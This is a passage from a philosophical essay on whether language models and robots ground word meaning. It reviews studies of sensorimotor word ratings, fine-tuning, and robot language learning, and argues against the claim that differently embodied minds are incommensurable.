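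Matching distances can conceal serious errors. If a model reversed both scales, it would rate pasta (2, 0), noodles (2, 1) and roses (0, 5). The distances would stay the same, but roses would be rated odourless and delicious. Xu and colleagues would have caught this because they also compared the individual scales. Still, two systems can have the same relations among concepts and disagree about every concept, which is a small version of Newman's problem that a pattern fits more than one set of objects.

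The researchers also tested whether training on images helped. GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, resembled people more closely on scales related to vision and on related ones such as touch. This suggests that training on images helps, but these models also differed from their predecessors in other ways. Images are also not always enough. GPT-4o-mini can take images as input, but in a later study, without training for the task, its ratings of how far people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, slightly worse than guessing.

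That study, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), tried a simpler remedy than giving the model a body. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on other words. The similarity between its arrangement of words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match on movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

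Wu and colleagues describe this as closing an "embodiment gap", which is misleading because the model only received a table of numbers that people had produced from their own experience. It did not gain a body or any new way to sense things. The improvement was also narrow. The model's ratings hardly improved when the researchers instead trained it on human judgements in question-and-answer form.

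The result also affects how to read Xu and colleagues. If a few thousand ratings can remove most of the mismatch, the mismatch was not good evidence that the model lacked contact with the world, and removing it is no evidence that the model has gained any. A model's ratings show how its concepts relate to one another, but whether those concepts connect to anything in the world depends on their history.

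*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the concepts of grounded and ungrounded models do not measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. This is sensible advice for the paper's purpose, which is to help psychologists use language models to explain human behaviour, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the question of what words refer to. Models whose concepts measure the same could still differ in their connection to the things words refer to, just as a tourist who has memorised a map of Paris may draw the same map as one who has walked around the city.

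### Robots that learn words by acting

A robot that learns words while handling objects has a more direct connection to those objects than a language model does. In *Development of compositionality through interactive learning of language and action of robots* (2025), Prasanna Vijayaraghavan and colleagues trained a neural network on language, vision and a robot arm's joint positions together. The arm manipulated coloured blocks, and short phrases described its actions.

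Vijayaraghavan and colleagues tested whether the network could carry out combinations of verbs and nouns that were not in its training. Four colours and three actions, for example, make 12 possible commands. A robot trained on nine of them could work out the other three if it had learned what words such as "red" and "left" each contribute, but not if it had learned each command separately. The network did much better with new combinations when its training had included a greater variety of them. The researchers concluded that learning to move had helped to organise the part of the network that handled language.

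This is good evidence that a machine can learn words and movements together in a way that lets it recombine them, but weaker evidence that it needed the movements to learn the words. The main comparison was between more and less varied training, and variety also helps systems that never move. Testing the role of action would require comparing the robot with a network trained on the same images and phrases but without the joint data, and asking both about the blocks instead of having them move anything.

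Felix Hill and colleagues, whose agent learned the word "dax" in a virtual room, came closer to such a test in another study from 2020. An agent in a simple grid world followed new instructions more successfully if its view moved with it than if it saw the whole grid from a fixed position. In three-dimensional rooms, agents also benefited from seeing objects from many angles. The researchers attributed much of the improvement to the variety of the agents' views. Acting is a good way to get varied views, but a film shot by someone else moving around could also provide them.

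In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on such a film. A child had worn a camera on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the network learned from 61 hours of the video and the words people spoke during it. When given a word and four pictures, it chose the matching picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The experiment resembles the thought experiment with the implants, but without any record of motor signals. The network learned what some ordinary words refer to without ever moving, though it benefited from the child's movements, since he decided what to look at.

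In models that combine vision, language and action in one network, knowing what words mean so far seems to help robots act more than acting helps them learn what words mean. Google DeepMind built RT-2 in 2023 by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it to output robot movements as well. In situations not covered by its robot training, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a predecessor without that background. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it could choose a toy dinosaur because it had learned the connection from the web, although no one had taught the robot that phrase.

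In 2025, researchers at the company Physical Intelligence found that adding a new component for continuous movement to a robot's vision and language network could damage what the network had already learned. When they prevented the new component's training signals from altering the network, and trained the network on simpler codes for movements instead, the robots learned faster and generalised better. This result comes from one way of building robots, but it suggests that practice in acting does not always deepen a system's grasp of words.

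Later in 2025, the same company let robots learn from their own attempts at tasks such as making espresso and folding boxes, with occasional corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled how much the robots got done in the same time. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, such learning is strong evidence of contact with real cups and boxes. But the company measured completed tasks, and people decided what counted as a good espresso. The robots' success therefore shows competence and contact, but it doesn't show that anything went well for the robots themselves.

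### Whether different bodies make worlds incommensurable

However much robots improve, their bodies will differ from ours. If own-worlds depend on bodies, this difference alone might make a machine's world what De Loor and colleagues call incommensurable with the human one.

The argument would also rule out understanding between many people. They define a person's own-world as "unique to that person" and inseparable from her experience and sensorimotor capacities. Blind and sighted people have different sensorimotor capacities, and so do people with and without arms. If any such difference made two worlds incommensurable, a blind woman and her sighted husband could not understand each other when they talked about their cat. But they can talk about its shape, fur and even colour, and when they disagree, each can usually work out why.

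A defender can reasonably say that the difference is one of degree. The couple share hunger, touch, pain and a language, whereas a robot may share only the language, and only in a limited sense. But then a difference in bodies is no longer enough, and the defender has to say which differences matter and how large they must be. The studies of blind people suggest that the answer varies by topic. Blind and sighted people agree closely about the shapes of animals but much less about their colours, so a machine's understanding might likewise be close to ours on some subjects and remote on others.

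The word "incommensurable" originally comes from geometry, and there it does not mean that two things are impossible to compare. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. If the side were *n* units long and the diagonal *m*, Pythagoras' theorem would give

*m*² = 2*n*²

This is impossible, because the factor 2 occurs an even number of times in *m*² and an odd number of times in 2*n*². But we can still compare the two lengths, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Two own-worlds might similarly lack a common unit and still be comparable in particular respects. This would reconcile two words that De Loor and colleagues use, but not their statement that the meaning machines construct "cannot be compared" with ours.

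Their more specific reason was that physical nature is continuous while digital systems are discrete. This difference matters less than it sounds. A compact disc stores music as 44,100 numbers a second for each channel, enough to reproduce every frequency that people can hear, and nobody thinks the recording and the concert belong to incommensurable worlds. A robot's motors and the objects it pushes are also as continuous as a person's arm.

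De Loor and colleagues add that, whatever interface connects a machine to its environment, the interaction is only "a disturbance of the digital sensorimotor system". But they describe living things in nearly the same way. In their summary of autopoiesis, the environment only disrupts an organism, without putting a picture of itself into it, and the organism responds according to its own structure. If a bacterium can be disturbed from outside and still have an own-world, such disturbance can't be what deprives a machine of one.

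The remaining difference is metabolism, which De Loor and colleagues mention together with continuity. A robot's lack of metabolism is a serious difference, but it concerns whether the machine has norms of its own, and it would remain even if the machine's body were outwardly identical to ours. This lack gives no reason to think a robot and a person could not have similar concepts of a door.

### What each reading needs

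De Loor and colleagues' fifth premise is that their machine's sense-making would be comparable to a human's. Whether the evidence supports this depends on which of the two readings of their argument is used.

| | The machine itself understands | Meaning arises in the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Some, but it could be limited | Enough to keep a person engaged |
| Relations among concepts | Some overlap with ours | Enough overlap for the shared activity |
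| Contact with things | Needed | Needed with whatever the two are acting on |
| Norms of its own | Needed | The person's are enough |
| Lived experience | Disputed | The person's is enough |

For a machine itself to understand, it needs contact with the world and norms more than competence. A toddler can't prove theorems, but she makes sense of a staircase. Her concepts also differ from an adult's, so the machine's would not have to match ours exactly. But the staircase can be a danger or a challenge to her only if something matters to her, and the machine would need an equivalent. Success at proving theorems, rating words or folding boxes is not evidence that it has one.

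It is disputed whether understanding comparable to ours requires lived experience. De Loor and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their argument, but they also say that enaction takes the idea of first-hand experience from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and that understanding the mind requires it. Someone who accepts this may reply that sense-making without experience would resemble ours only from the outside, while someone who thinks that meaning depends on norms alone could accept that a machine understood without feeling anything. This dispute can't be settled by studies of blind people, since they lack one kind of experience and a machine may lack every kind.

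On the interactive reading, the premise requires much less. Suppose a woman and a robot carry a sofa up a narrow staircase. The robot has to feel when she pauses, tilt its end at the landing and understand "a bit to your left" well enough to move the right way. It needs some competence, a few concepts that fit hers and contact with the same sofa, and machines have already shown each of these separately. Only she has to care whether the sofa scrapes the wall. The activity would be comparable to carrying a sofa with another person only in how it went, since a human partner would also care about getting the sofa to the top safely.
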